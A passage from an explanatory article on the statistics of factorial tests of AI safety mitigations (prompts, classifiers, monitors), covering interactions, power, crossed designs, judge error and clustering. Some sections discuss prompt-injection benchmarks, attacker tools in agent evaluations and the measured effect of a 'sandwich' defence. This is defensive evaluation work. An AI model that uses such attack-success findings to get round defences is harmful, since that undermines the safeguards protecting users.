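and the rest goes to A's effect with B on. If outcomes varied equally in every cell, these weights would give the most precise average available, because the simple effect with more data behind it counts for more. The following table keeps the failure rates of the running example and changes only the number of cases in each cell.

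| Cases (neither, A, B, both) | Weight with B off | Weight with B on | Coefficient on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0.500 | 0.500 | −0.125 |
| 250, 50, 50, 50 | 0.625 | 0.375 | −0.144 |
| 50, 50, 50, 250 | 0.375 | 0.625 | −0.106 |

In any configuration the developer could deploy, the prompt's effect is either −0.20 or −0.05, and none of these coefficients equals either value. Shifting the codes doesn't change the slopes of an additive regression, so the developer can't use it to choose the weights.

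The additive regression also gives inaccurate failure rates. With equal cell sizes, the fitted rates are 0.3625 with neither mitigation, 0.2375 with A alone, 0.1375 with B alone and 0.0125 with both. The observed rate with both is 0.05, four times the fitted rate.

Leaving out B altogether can be worse. With cells of 250, 50, 50 and 50, a regression on A alone compares a failure rate of 0.125 with the prompt on and 0.35 with it off. The difference of −0.225 is larger in magnitude than either simple effect. The classifier was on in half of the cases with the prompt but a sixth of those without it, so the difference includes part of the classifier's effect. Zhao and Ding exclude such regressions from their recommendations because they are biased in general.

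With three mitigations, an analyst might keep the two-way interactions and drop only the three-way one. Zhao and Ding prove that each remaining coefficient then changes by a fixed multiple of the omitted interaction, and a larger test doesn't reduce this bias. In the earlier example with a monitor, C, the three-way interaction was −0.18. With equal cells and 0/1 coding, omitting it has these consequences:

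| Quantity | Saturated | Without the three-way term |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of A with B and C off | −0.20 | −0.155 |
| Interaction of A and B with C off | +0.15 | +0.06 |
| Effect of A with B and C on | −0.05 | −0.005 |

For a developer who runs the classifier and the monitor on everything, adding the prompt lowers the failure rate from 0.06 to 0.01, but the developer would conclude from the last column that it adds almost nothing.

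This problem disappears if the cells are equal in size and the analyst centres the factors. Dropping any set of interactions then leaves the other coefficients unchanged, because the columns of the regression are uncorrelated. The coefficient on A is the standard main effect, −0.08, with or without the interactions. It is still an average, so the developer should not add coefficients together to predict the failure rate of a particular stack.

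An analyst who drops terms should also respect marginality, the rule that a regression with an interaction must keep its main effects. Under 0/1 coding, dropping A while keeping AB would force the prompt's estimated effect to be zero when the classifier is off. Bailey (2017), in *Inference from Randomized (Factorial) Experiments*, calls marginality essential for interpreting data from any factorial experiment.

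### When leaving the interaction out pays

Additive regressions are popular because they are more precise when the interaction is small. Walwyn and colleagues trace the clinical version of this argument to Richard Peto, who wrote in 1978 that a factorial trial could give two answers for the price of one. ISIS-2, a famous example, randomised 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks to streptokinase, aspirin, both or neither. The investigators assumed that the drugs did not interact, so every patient could contribute to the estimate for each drug. They reported that the effects on vascular deaths appeared additive.

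The assumption can fail badly. Walwyn and colleagues give an example simplified from a trial of text messages for people trying to stop smoking, with two kinds of message and 1,310 smokers. A month later, about 41% of those who received neither kind were not smoking, compared with 43% of those who received either kind alone and 31% of those who received both. Each kind therefore appears roughly harmless alone, and the damage occurs when people receive both. But each has a main effect of −5 percentage points, which suggests that both are harmful.

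When cells are equal in size, the additive coefficient on A differs on average from each of A's simple effects by half the interaction. If outcomes also vary equally in every cell, it has half the variance of a simple effect estimated from two cells. Omitting the interaction therefore estimates a simple effect with lower mean squared error whenever the true interaction is smaller in magnitude than the standard error of its estimate.

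Mitigations change this calculation, because outcomes vary less where failures are rare. In the running example:

| Estimate of A's effect | Standard error | Interaction at which the additive coefficient stops being better |
|---|---|---|
| Additive coefficient | 0.037 | |
| Simple effect with B off | 0.064 | about 0.10 |
| Simple effect with B on | 0.037 | about 0.01 |

Pooling all four cells barely improves the precision of the prompt's estimated effect with the classifier on, because the two cells without the classifier are the noisy ones. The additive coefficient has nearly the same standard error as the simple effect but differs from it by 0.075. A developer who wants to know what the prompt adds to an existing classifier therefore has little reason to drop the interaction, even if it is small.

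Zhao and Ding prove that unsaturated regressions are more precise than saturated ones if every unit has the same treatment effects, and they show by counterexample that this can fail when effects differ. Since nobody can verify that an omitted interaction is zero, they consider the saturated regression safer when the sample is large enough. With many mitigations and few cases per cell, however, they accept that leaving out small higher-order interactions may reduce the overall error. A developer with eight mitigations and 1,000 test cases has to simplify, because there are only about four cases for each of the 256 cells.

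### Published results and the preliminary test

Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025), in *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, found 27 factorial experiments published in the top five economics journals between 2007 and 2017. Nineteen of them used additive models, which leave out the interactions. When Muralidharan and colleagues included the interactions, more than half of the results lost statistical significance.

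The reanalysis shows that the significance of the published results depended on an assumption about interactions that the experiments were often too small to check. It doesn't show that more than half of the results were wrong. The saturated coefficient is a simple effect, and its standard error is about 1.4 times as large as in a model without interactions when outcomes vary equally across arms. A result 2.5 standard errors from zero would therefore fall to 1.8 even if the estimate did not change.

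Muralidharan and colleagues warn against testing the interaction first and dropping it if it isn't significant. The test may be too small to detect a real interaction, and the standard errors of the additive regression don't account for the analyst having used the same data to choose that regression. According to Walwyn and colleagues, however, a 2002 paper on clinical trials recommended this procedure where researchers did not expect large interactions.

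In the running example, suppose the four failure rates are exact, so the true interaction is +0.15. With 100 cases per cell, the preliminary test misses this interaction 47% of the time, and the developer then reports the additive coefficient. By a normal approximation, the reported "95%" interval covers the prompt's true effect with the classifier on about 81% of the time, and its true effect with the classifier off about 65% of the time. Always using the saturated regression would bring both figures to about 95%.

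The remedy is to choose the regression before seeing the data and report the interaction whatever its size. Under a reporting guideline for factorial trials, researchers should now state whether an interaction is plausible and give its estimate and precision for each main comparison. Some statisticians are also developing methods that use the data to select terms without invalidating the intervals. *Forward selection and post-selection inference in factorial designs* (Shi, 2024) presents one, with separate theory for when it selects the right terms and when it doesn't.

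### How many runs an interaction needs

Interactions are harder to detect than main effects because an interaction combines four noisy averages at full weight, while a main effect combines the same four at half weight. In a balanced design, the main effect's standard error is therefore half as large (0.037 against 0.074 in the running example). Detecting an interaction the same size as a main effect takes four times as many runs, and detecting an interaction half that size takes sixteen times as many.

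Yates nevertheless wrote that the experiment determines main effects and interactions with equal precision. This is true of the halved interaction he used, but halving an interaction does not make it easier to detect.

For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of cases needed in each cell is approximately

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sum_z c_z^2\,\bar Y(z)\big(1-\bar Y(z)\big)}{\tau^2}$$

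where $c_z$ is the weight of cell $z$ in the effect and $\tau$ is the effect's true size. For the interaction, every $c_z^2$ is 1 and the sum is 0.5375. The formula gives:

| Effect | True size | Cases per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect of A | −0.125 | about 70 |
| Interaction | +0.15 | about 190 |
| Interaction half as large | +0.075 | about 750 |
| Effect of A with B on | −0.05 | about 430, in two cells only |

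The third row assumes that the failure rates, and so the variances, stay roughly the same. The total rises from about 750 runs in the second row to 3,000 in the third. For the last row, a developer who already runs the classifier could skip the two cells without it and use about 860 runs, but would then learn nothing about the interaction.

Rarer failures require even more cases. If all four failure rates were a tenth as large, the interaction would be 0.015, and detecting it would take about 2,500 cases per cell.

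A developer can estimate the interaction slightly more precisely by assigning more cases to the cells where outcomes vary most. Pashley and colleagues describe allocating cases in proportion to each cell's standard deviation. For 400 cases with the failure rates of the running example, that means 139 with neither mitigation, 114 with A, 85 with B and 62 with both. The variance of the interaction falls by about 8%, but the standard error of the prompt's effect with the classifier on rises from 0.037 to 0.043, because this allocation takes cases from the two cells used to estimate that effect.

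### Many mitigations, many tests

A complete test of $k$ mitigations yields $2^k-1$ main effects and interactions, or 31 for five mitigations. If every true effect were zero and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be about 80%. With ten mitigations there are 1,023 effects, and about 51 would appear significant by chance.

The simplest protection against false positives is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. In the pilot study of California lawyers, Pashley and colleagues estimated seven effects from 96 emails. The reply rate was 18.75 percentage points higher for senders whose names suggested they were white, with a p-value of 0.041. The correction raised that p-value to 0.29 and the other six to 1.00. It would also raise the sample size for a new study from 768 lawyers to 1,152.

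Pashley and colleagues argue against the correction in screening studies, which usually include many negligible effects, because correcting for all of them hides the real ones. Their argument is reasonable when a follow-up test will check any promising effect, but harder to defend when the developer will remove a mitigation based on the result. In the running example, correcting for only the two main effects and the interaction raises the interaction's p-value from 0.042 to about 0.13.

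Developers can avoid much of the problem by naming a few comparisons in advance. For most developers, the obvious choice is to test the effect of each mitigation with the rest of the planned stack on. With five mitigations, that means five tests instead of 31.

### Cells with no failures

Good mitigations create a further difficulty because they can leave cells with no failures. Such a cell adds nothing to the standard error, so a comparison between two of them has a standard error of exactly zero.

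In the test by Chen and colleagues, no attack succeeded with all four defences on or with all but the marker on. The usual formula therefore gives the marker's effect, with the other three on, as zero with a margin of error of zero. But each cell had only 240 runs, so the exact 95% interval for its true success rate extends to about 1.5%, and the marker could still be stopping one attack in a hundred.

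*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns that error bars based on the central limit theorem work well for tests with thousands of examples but are usually far too narrow for small, specialised tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. It recommends other frequentist and Bayesian methods that are nearly as easy to use.

By that standard, the cells in the running example are small, and comparisons that use the cell with only five failures need the most caution.

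A simple Bayesian alternative starts by treating every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, updates this separately for each cell, and calculates the range of plausible differences. For the marker, this gives an interval from about −1.2 to +1.2 percentage points instead of a single point at zero. Neyman's intervals rest on random assignment alone, whereas this one also assumes that the runs in a cell are independent draws with a common failure rate. The extra assumption weakens the justification for the interval, but an interval of zero width is plainly wrong.

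The upper limit for a cell with no failures falls slowly as runs are added. To lower it from 1.5% to 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,700 runs without a failure.

### Running only some of the combinations

The number of cells doubles with each new mitigation, so experimenters often run a carefully chosen fraction of them. Sengupta did this in the study of small language models, which tested five changes: an attention gate (G), the Muon optimiser (M), extra normalisation (S), specialised sub-networks called experts (E) and a hybrid architecture (H). None of these is a safety mitigation, and the outcome was prediction error, but the design would work the same way for mitigations.

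Five changes allow 32 combinations, and Sengupta trained models with 16 of them. Coding each change as +1 when on and −1 when off, these are the combinations that satisfy

$$x_G\,x_M\,x_S\,x_E\,x_H=+1$$

That condition selects the five models with one change, the ten with three and the one with all five. It excludes the unchanged baseline. Each change is on in half of the models, and each pair of changes appears equally often in all four on-off combinations, so the 16 models are enough to estimate five main effects and ten two-way interactions.

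The saving has a price called aliasing. Multiplying both sides of the condition by $x_S\,x_E\,x_H$ gives

$$x_G\,x_M=x_S\,x_E\,x_H$$

because any code squared is 1. In the 16 models, the column for the GM interaction is therefore identical to the column for the three-way interaction SEH. The contrast that Sengupta measured, +0.0116, is the sum of the two. It might be all GM, or it might be a GM interaction of +0.030 and an SEH interaction of −0.018. In the same way, every main effect is mixed with the four-way interaction of the other changes.

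Sengupta trained each of the 16 models twice, with different random seeds. With a single run per combination, the 16 coefficients fit the 16 results exactly, leaving no residual variation from which to measure noise. Sengupta first estimated the run-to-run standard deviation at about 0.020, using a standard method that assumes most effects are zero. The repeated runs gave an estimate of 0.0036. Only three main effects stood out from the noise in the first analysis, compared with four main effects and six two-way contrasts in the second. The three largest interaction contrasts from the first seed kept their signs and remained clear of the noise with the second seed.

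Repeating the same 16 combinations can't undo aliasing, though, because it only makes the estimate of the sum of GM and SEH more precise. Separating them requires new combinations, either the other 16 or a few chosen for the purpose. Sengupta never trained the model with every change except the gate, for example, so the gate's near-zero average effect doesn't mean that removing it from the model with all five changes would help.

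Experimenters usually deal with aliasing by assuming that interactions of three or more factors are negligible. This is less plausible when the mitigations are strong. Suppose each of five mitigations removes the same fixed proportion of the remaining failures. If the proportion is 50%, a half-fraction like Sengupta's understates each main effect by about 4%. If it is 90%, the half-fraction understates each main effect by about 55%, because each mitigation leaves so few failures for the others to remove that even the four-way interaction is more than half the size of a main effect. Analysing the logarithm of the failure rate would remove these interactions, but the logarithm is undefined for a cell with no failures.

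Smaller experiments are riskier still. With three mitigations, the corresponding half-fraction consists of each mitigation alone and all three together, which a developer might well choose without thinking of it as a fractional design. The earlier example with a monitor gives these failure rates:

| Mitigations on | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| A only (prompt) | 0.20 |
| B only (classifier) | 0.10 |
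| C only (monitor) | 0.10 |
| All three | 0.01 |

The average failure rate is 0.105 with the prompt on and 0.10 with it off, so the prompt appears to increase failures slightly. In the complete test, the prompt reduces failures in all four settings of the other mitigations, and its main effect is −0.08. The half-fraction estimate is the sum of this main effect and the BC interaction, which is +0.085 on the halved scale because the classifier and the monitor stop many of the same failures. More runs in each of the four cells would not remove this error.

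Screening designs for larger numbers of factors have a milder form of the problem. Chang and Li distinguish designs in which any two effects are either fully aliased or completely separate from designs in which they may be partly aliased. The design that tests 11 factors in 12 combinations is partly aliased. Each of its 55 two-way interactions biases the estimated main effects of the other nine factors by a third of the interaction's size, in either direction. Each bias is limited, but together they can add up.

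Chang and Li describe a drug-formulation study that used such a design only as a first step. The researchers screened eight factors in 12 combinations, picked three, and then ran all eight combinations of those three. A developer with many candidate mitigations could do the same, provided the screening stage doesn't discard a mitigation just because its main effect looks small.

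## What is random when an AI system is tested

Every standard error so far is based on the assumption that each test case runs in only one cell. Neyman's field trial had to work that way, because a plot can grow only one variety in a season. But a test case is a request, and a developer can send it to the system in all four cells. Evaluators call this a crossed design. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used one in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* to test six language models on five benchmarks, with and without feedback on their answers. Every model made five separate attempts at every task in each condition.

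Crossing removes the source of chance in Neyman's proof. In the running example, each cell's failure rate was uncertain because only 100 of the 400 cases ran there. If all 400 run in every cell, then $N_z=N$ and the variance of each cell average, $(1/N_z-1/N)\,S^2(z)$, is zero. If the system is also deterministic and the scoring is perfect, the developer sees all four potential outcomes of every case and knows the interaction on this benchmark exactly.

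In most tests, some uncertainty comes from the choice of test cases, randomness in the model's answers or scoring errors. Random assignment can't justify a margin of error for any of these, so the developer has to justify it another way.

### The paired standard error

Suppose the developer can afford 400 runs and spends them on 100 cases, each run once in every cell. The system is deterministic, and the cases turn out as follows:

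| What happens to the case | Number of cases | The case's own interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless with neither mitigation | 60 | 0 |
| Either mitigation alone stops it | 17 | +1 |
| Only the classifier stops it | 13 | 0 |
| Only the safety prompt stops it | 3 | 0 |
| Only the two together stop it | 2 | −1 |
| Nothing stops it | 5 | 0 |

These counts give the usual failure rates of 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The average of the 100 individual interactions is $(17-2)/100=0.15$. A randomised test could only bound the number of cases that either mitigation alone would stop, but here the developer can count them.

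The standard error comes from the spread of the individual interactions. With $n$ cases,

$$\text{standard error}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\tau_i-\hat\tau)^2}$$

In the example, the crossed test has a standard error of 0.041 and a 95% interval from 0.069 to 0.231. The randomised test used the same number of runs and had a standard error of 0.074. It would need about 1,300 runs to match the crossed test's standard error.

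The figure of 0.041 describes how much the interaction would vary if the developer drew another 100 cases from the same source. It is irrelevant to a developer who cares only about these 100 cases, for which the interaction is exactly 0.15. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes the sampling assumption explicit by treating the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from an unseen, infinite population.

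That assumption is harder to defend than random assignment, because benchmark authors usually write or collect their questions rather than sampling them at random. A developer can make it true by sampling requests at random from logs of real traffic, and the interval then applies to that traffic. Otherwise the interval is only a rough guide.

### Why the usual robust standard error fails

If the developer entered the 400 runs in the saturated regression, the interaction coefficient would still be 0.15, but the robust standard error would be 0.074, which is 79% too large. The theorems that justify this standard error, including those of Zhao and Ding, assume that each unit runs in one cell, and the formula adds up the variances of the four cell averages as if different cases had produced them. In a crossed design, the variance of the coefficient is $S^2_\tau/n$, where $S^2_\tau$ is again the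 variance of the individual interactions, which a randomised test can't estimate. This variance also depends on the covariances between outcomes of the same case, which enter with a minus sign for four of the six pairs of cells. A request that is dangerous in one cell tends to be dangerous in the others, so the covariances are usually positive and reduce the variance.

The formula for independent runs can also understate the standard error. Suppose every request causes a failure when there is no mitigation. For half of the requests, either mitigation alone prevents the failure, and for the other half both are needed. The failure rate is then 1 with neither mitigation, 0.5 with either one alone and 0 with both, so the average interaction is zero. But every individual interaction is +1 or −1, with a variance of 1. The formula for independent runs gives $0.25+0.25=0.5$, which makes the standard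 error 29% too small. The usual robust standard error is therefore not a safe choice for a crossed test, even though it is conservative on average in a randomised one.

Clustering by test case solves the problem. A clustered standard error adds up the signed residuals that belong to the same case before squaring them. If a case runs once in each cell, that sum is

$$\big[Y_i(11)-\hat Y(11)\big]-\big[Y_i(10)-\hat Y(10)\big]-\big[Y_i(01)-\hat Y(01)\big]+\big[Y_i(00)-\hat Y(00)\big]=\tau_i-\hat\tau$$

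The clustered variance is therefore $\frac{1}{n^2}\sum(\tau_i-\hat\tau)^2$, which is the paired variance times $(n-1)/n$. Software that multiplies it by $n/(n-1)$ reproduces the paired result exactly.

The two methods give the same result if every case has the same number of runs in every cell. They can differ when runs are missing, because the regression still uses a case's remaining runs while the paired calculation drops the case. Adding an indicator for each case leaves the coefficient unchanged in a balanced test, but some software then counts 100 extra coefficients in its small-sample correction, which makes the standard error about 15% too large.

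Clustering at too fine a level is a worse mistake. *At What Level Should One Cluster Standard Errors* (de Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar, 2019) examines experiments that match units such as villages into pairs and treat one of each pair. Researchers usually included an indicator for each pair but clustered by village. If the villages have equal numbers of observations, this gives exactly half the variance that clustering by pair does. When the treatment has the same effect in every pair, a test at the 5% level then produces false positives 16.5% of the time. In 372 published regressions, clustering by pair reduced the number of significant effects from 162 to 109.

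The same algebra applies when a developer runs each case 20 times in each of two cells. If the regression has an indicator for every case, clustering by case and cell gives half the correct variance, so the developer should cluster by case.

### Randomness in the model's answers

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same request may draw a harmful answer on one run and a refusal on the next. Miller separates a question's average score from the random variation around it. Let $p_i(z)$ be the probability that case $i$ fails in cell $z$, and let $\tau_i$ now be the interaction calculated from these four probabilities. With $K$ independent runs of every case in every cell,

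$$\operatorname{var}(\hat\tau)=\frac1n\Big[\operatorname{var}(\tau_i)+\frac1K\sum_z\operatorname{avg}_i\,p_i(z)\big(1-p_i(z)\big)\Big]$$

The first term reflects differences between cases and the second reflects randomness in the answers. Repeating runs reduces only the second.

Suppose that half of the cases are hard, with failure probabilities of 0.70, 0.35, 0.18 and 0.09 in the four cells, and half are easy, with 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. The average failure rates are the same as before. With 100 cases, the standard errors of the interaction are:

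| System | Runs of each case in each cell | For these 100 cases | For similar cases in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic (previous example) | 1 | 0 | 0.041 |
| Random answers | 1 | 0.065 | 0.066 |
| Random answers | 10 | 0.020 | 0.023 |

The developer can estimate the last column from the spread of the individual interactions, without repeat runs. To estimate the second-to-last column, the developer needs to run each case at least twice in each cell to measure how much the outcome varies when nothing else changes.

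Repeated runs of a test case do not count as extra test cases. In the last row, the developer has 1,000 runs with neither mitigation. Treating these runs as independent gives a standard error of 0.015 for the baseline failure rate, but the correct figure for similar cases is 0.032. The developer should average the repeats for each case before calculating the standard error. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, instead resamples whole cases with all their repeats.

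Miller advised evaluators to repeat runs but did not measure how much this would help on real benchmarks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured this for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that randomness in the answers usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the difference between two models' scores typically has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Pairing by question lowers it to about 4, and also averaging over repeats lowers it to between 1 and 2. Wang expects larger gains in controlled experiments on similar systems, and a test that only switches mitigations on and off is such an experiment.

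Miller advises against setting a model's temperature to zero to avoid repeats. This setting makes the model always pick the most likely next word, so the test covers a different system from the one users will have. It can also increase the differences between cases. Suppose a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4.

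A temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers either. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites work in which the standard deviation of accuracy between runs at that setting was as high as nine percentage points.

Rerunning identical requests also misses the variation caused by wording, which can be larger. In tests of three models that call software tools, *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that rewording prompts without changing their meaning produced a median standard deviation 11 to 58 times as large as rerunning identical prompts did. A developer who wants results that hold for other wordings should therefore include several versions of each request and average over them.

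### Errors in scoring

Developers often use another language model, called a judge, to classify answers as harmful or harmless. Suppose the judge catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The four failure rates become 0.35, 0.20, 0.125 and 0.0875, and the measured interaction falls from 0.15 to 0.1125. The false alarms add the same constant to all four rates, so they cancel out of the interaction. But every effect shrinks by a quarter, because the judge flags harmful answers only 75 percentage points more often than harmless ones. Adding test cases makes the estimate more precise but does not correct this bias.

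Messing measured how much the choice of judge affects scores on a safety benchmark, using 141 answers from four models and a panel of three judges. Differences between the judges' average ratings accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall score. Disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%, and the wording of the judge's prompt for less than 0.5%. In this application and one other, standard errors that ignored such variation were 53% to 70% too small.

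These figures are for an overall score. If the same judges scored all four cells, part of the disagreement would cancel in an interaction, but the developer can't assume that all of it would. Messing's calculations suggest that using three judges with three prompts each would cut the standard error of the safety score by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and eight repeats would cut it by only about 5% more, at 120 times the cost. A developer could run a small pilot with several judges and also have people label some of the answers, since judges can agree and still be wrong.

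### Related test cases

Safety tests often build many cases from a few attack templates. If a mitigation handles one template well, it may handle every case built from that template, so 400 cases can contain much less information than 400 unrelated requests. Miller recommends clustering standard errors by the shared source. On DROP, a benchmark with many questions about each passage of text, clustering made the standard error of the average score three times as large.

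Pairing by case doesn't remove this problem, because the differences between cells can be similar within a template. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) measures this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance:

$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the average number of cases in a cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation between the paired differences of two cases in the same cluster. For nine pairs of models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 14 subjects, the median design effect was 1.88 and the largest was 31.5. The largest value arose because the gap between the two models in that pair came mostly from particular subjects.

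In a safety test with 40 templates and 10 cases per template, a correlation of 0.2 gives a design effect of 2.8, which makes the standard error 67% larger. The simplest remedy is to average the individual interactions within each template and work with the 40 averages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar approach that resamples questions together with all their paraphrases.

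Some analysts use a mixed model, which represents each cluster's influence as a random effect. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's methods to several systems at once and compares them with the mixed model. The mixed model assumes the same variance for all clusters, which is only an approximation if the questions in some clusters are much more alike than those in others. Miller's clustered standard error doesn't need that assumption.

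### What counts as a unit

A developer can switch a safety prompt or a classifier on for a single run, but changing a training method means training another model. Suppose a developer trains one model with a new safety method and one without it, then tests both on 5,000 cases. The test measures those two models' failure rates precisely, but it can't show how much of the gap is due to the method, because two models trained by the same method also differ by chance. Each arm contains only one unit, the model, however many cases the developer runs. The developer can address this by training several models in each arm with different random seeds, as Sengupta did on a small scale.

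A test that combines a training method with a classifier has units of two sizes. Agricultural researchers call this a split-plot design because they apply one treatment to a whole plot and vary another within it. *Reconciling design-based and model-based causal inferences for split-plot experiments* (Zhao and Ding, 2021) describes an experiment in which researchers gave 14 mice different amounts of fatty acid, then altered a gene in only some of each mouse's neurons. The neurons provided many measurements, but the researchers had only 14 units, the mice, for judging the effect of the fatty acid.

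Their analysis requires at least two whole plots in each arm. Suppose a developer trains eight models, randomly choosing four for the new safety method, and tests each of them with the classifier on and off. The classifier changes the failure rate as follows:

| Training | Effect of the classifier in each model | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.28, −0.33, −0.30, −0.29 | −0.30 |
| New safety method | −0.10, −0.20, −0.15, −0.15 | −0.15 |

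The interaction between the training method and the classifier is +0.15, with a standard error of 0.023 calculated from the spread among the four models in each row. With so few models, a 95% interval based on a t distribution extends about 2.65 standard errors on either side of the estimate, rather than the usual 1.96. The interval is therefore 0.09 to 0.21. More test cases would make each of the eight effects more precise but would not substitute for testing a ninth model.

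The main effect of the training method is often harder to estimate than the method's interaction with the classifier. If one model happens to have a higher failure rate than the others, by the same amount with the classifier on or off, that difference cancels when the developer subtracts one rate from the other, but not when the developer compares the two training methods.

Zhao and Ding also show that when whole plots vary in size, the usual regression with clustered standard errors can give the wrong answer, even in large experiments. Weighting each observation by the inverse of its probability of being assigned to its cell solves this. A developer can avoid the problem by testing every model on the same number of cases in each setting.

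The randomised unit can also be larger than a run when the treatment is only a prompt. Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, tested whether the format of a written theory affects how similarly two language models turn it into a program. One format was ordinary prose, and the other listed what to hold fixed, what to change and what should happen. The experiment had 16 blocks of two slots, and a fair coin decided which slot got which format. In each slot, the two models each translated five theories, which made ten calls per slot and 320 in total.

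Panossian's experiment used only 16 coin tosses, so its sample size is 16, not 320. A single call has no score, because the outcome is the distance between programs that the two models wrote. The analysis calculates one contrast per block and compares the average contrast with its value under all $2^{16}=65{,}536$ ways the coins could have landed. One stage of the analysis compared how the programs' outputs responded when a single input changed, and the other used changes in two inputs at once. Neither stage supported the hypothesis, and only 19 of 108 registered checks passed.

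### Seeds, keys and the order of tools

Even a deterministic system can depend on details that nobody meant to test. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, call such details content-free state. They studied Agent Security Bench, a benchmark of 400 cases that each give an agent some ordinary tools and one attacker's tool. The benchmark's code stores the tools in a Python set, which has no fixed order, so the attacker's tool's position in the list depends on the hash seed, a number that Python normally picks at random when it starts.

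When Bounite and Iklassov reran the benchmark with the same seed on the same server, each of seven agents produced the same 400 results as before. Changing the seed changed up to 17% of one agent's results, but its attack success rate moved by at most five percentage points because many of the changes cancelled out. A crossed test with a fixed seed would therefore give an exact interaction, but only for the one arbitrary order of the tools set by that seed.

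Sorting the tools by name would make the order stable but not neutral. In this benchmark, the attackers' tools all have names starting with a capital letter and the ordinary tools all have names starting with a lower-case one, so standard sorting puts the attacker's tool first. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, attacks succeeded 48.2% of the time with sorted tools and 29.5% with the order reversed.

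Bounite and Iklassov instead order the tools using a key, a long random number that the evaluator draws and records. The key and a case's identifier together determine the order of that case's tools, so every case gets its own shuffle and anyone with the key can reproduce it. With the key fixed, changing the hash seed changed no agent's results. Changing the key still altered 13.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's results on average, since the agent has to see the tools in some order, but an evaluator can average results over several keys.

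Small effects depend on whether the cells share their keys. Bounite and Iklassov tested the "sandwich" defence, which repeats the user's task after every tool result. They first used six keys with the defence and a different six without it (disjoint keys), then compared the two conditions under the same keys (matched keys). The table gives the change in attack success rate in percentage points:

| Agent | Disjoint keys | Matched keys | Difference between the two sets of keys |
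|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.21 | −4.83 | +1.62 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.25 | +0.50 | +0.75 |

The last column is the difference between two sets of undefended runs, so it does not depend on the defence. This difference hid a third of the apparent benefit for Llama-3.1-8B and more than doubled the apparent harm for Qwen3.5-9B.

Bounite and Iklassov then ran a test fixed in advance, with eight new matched keys. The defence lowered Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate under every key, by 4.8 points on average. If the defence had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. All eight differences have the same sign in only 2 of the 256 possible sign patterns, which gives a p-value of 0.008, or 0.016 after correcting for two comparisons. For Qwen3.5-9B, the difference was +0.3 points and not significant.

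For two mitigations, the developer should run all four cells under each key and calculate a separate interaction for each. If a tool order raises the attack success rate by the same amount in every cell, its effect cancels out of the interaction. If the order changes how well a mitigation works, its effect remains, and averaging over keys gives the interaction for a random order. Bounite and Iklassov suggest at least eight keys when the expected effect is small.

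Using one ordinary hash seed for the whole test is worse than using keys, because the seed reorders the tools in every case at once, so the cases don't vary independently. Across seeds, the variance of the attack success rate was 1.7 times what independent cases would produce, compared with 0.9 times for keys. A standard error based on the spread between cases would miss this extra variation.

Sharing the seed that controls the model's word choices probably helps less than sharing the order of the tools. Wang calls fixing such seeds brittle because it works only for exactly the same model. A safety prompt changes the probabilities of the next word, so runs with and without the prompt can soon diverge even when they share a seed.

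### When runs affect each other

A crossed design requires that running a case in one cell doesn't affect its result in another. Panossian lists this as an assumption that the data can't test, and supports it by making every call with no shared conversation or memory. Agents with long-term memory can violate it. An agent that remembers an attack from a run with no mitigations may later resist the same attack because of that memory, not because of the safety prompt. The developer should start each run with a new session and empty memory or, if that is impossible, run each case in only one cell, as in Neyman's trial.

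Caches can also affect results. Bounite and Iklassov ran the same model on two servers with identical settings, except that one had prepared its calculations afresh and the other had loaded them from a cache. The servers gave different results on 116 of 397 cases. All four runs of a case should therefore use the same server, and the developer should check that repeating a run there gives the same result, or at least measure how often it doesn't.

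A model update during the test can distort the interaction in either direction. Suppose the developer completes one cell at a time, in the order neither, A, B, both, and an update lowers every later failure rate by 0.03:

| When the update happens | Measured interaction | Measured main effect of B |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.15 | −0.225 |
| After the first cell | 0.18 | −0.240 |
| After the second cell | 0.15 | −0.255 |
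| After the third cell | 0.12 | −0.240 |

The developer can prevent this by using a fixed version of the model, as Panossian did. If the provider doesn't offer one, the developer can limit the damage by running the four cells of each case together, because an update then happens partway through at most a few cases. The requests also have to stay the same across the four cells, which they don't if an attacker rewrites them for each cell.

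Graders who know which mitigations are on may score more leniently. Excusing two of the five harmful answers in the cell with both mitigations is enough to reverse the sign of the logistic interaction coefficient. Panossian's scoring program used neutral labels and fixed its scores before anyone linked them to the two formats. Removing the labels may not hide mitigations from graders, since a transcript can contain the safety prompt or the classifier's standard refusal.

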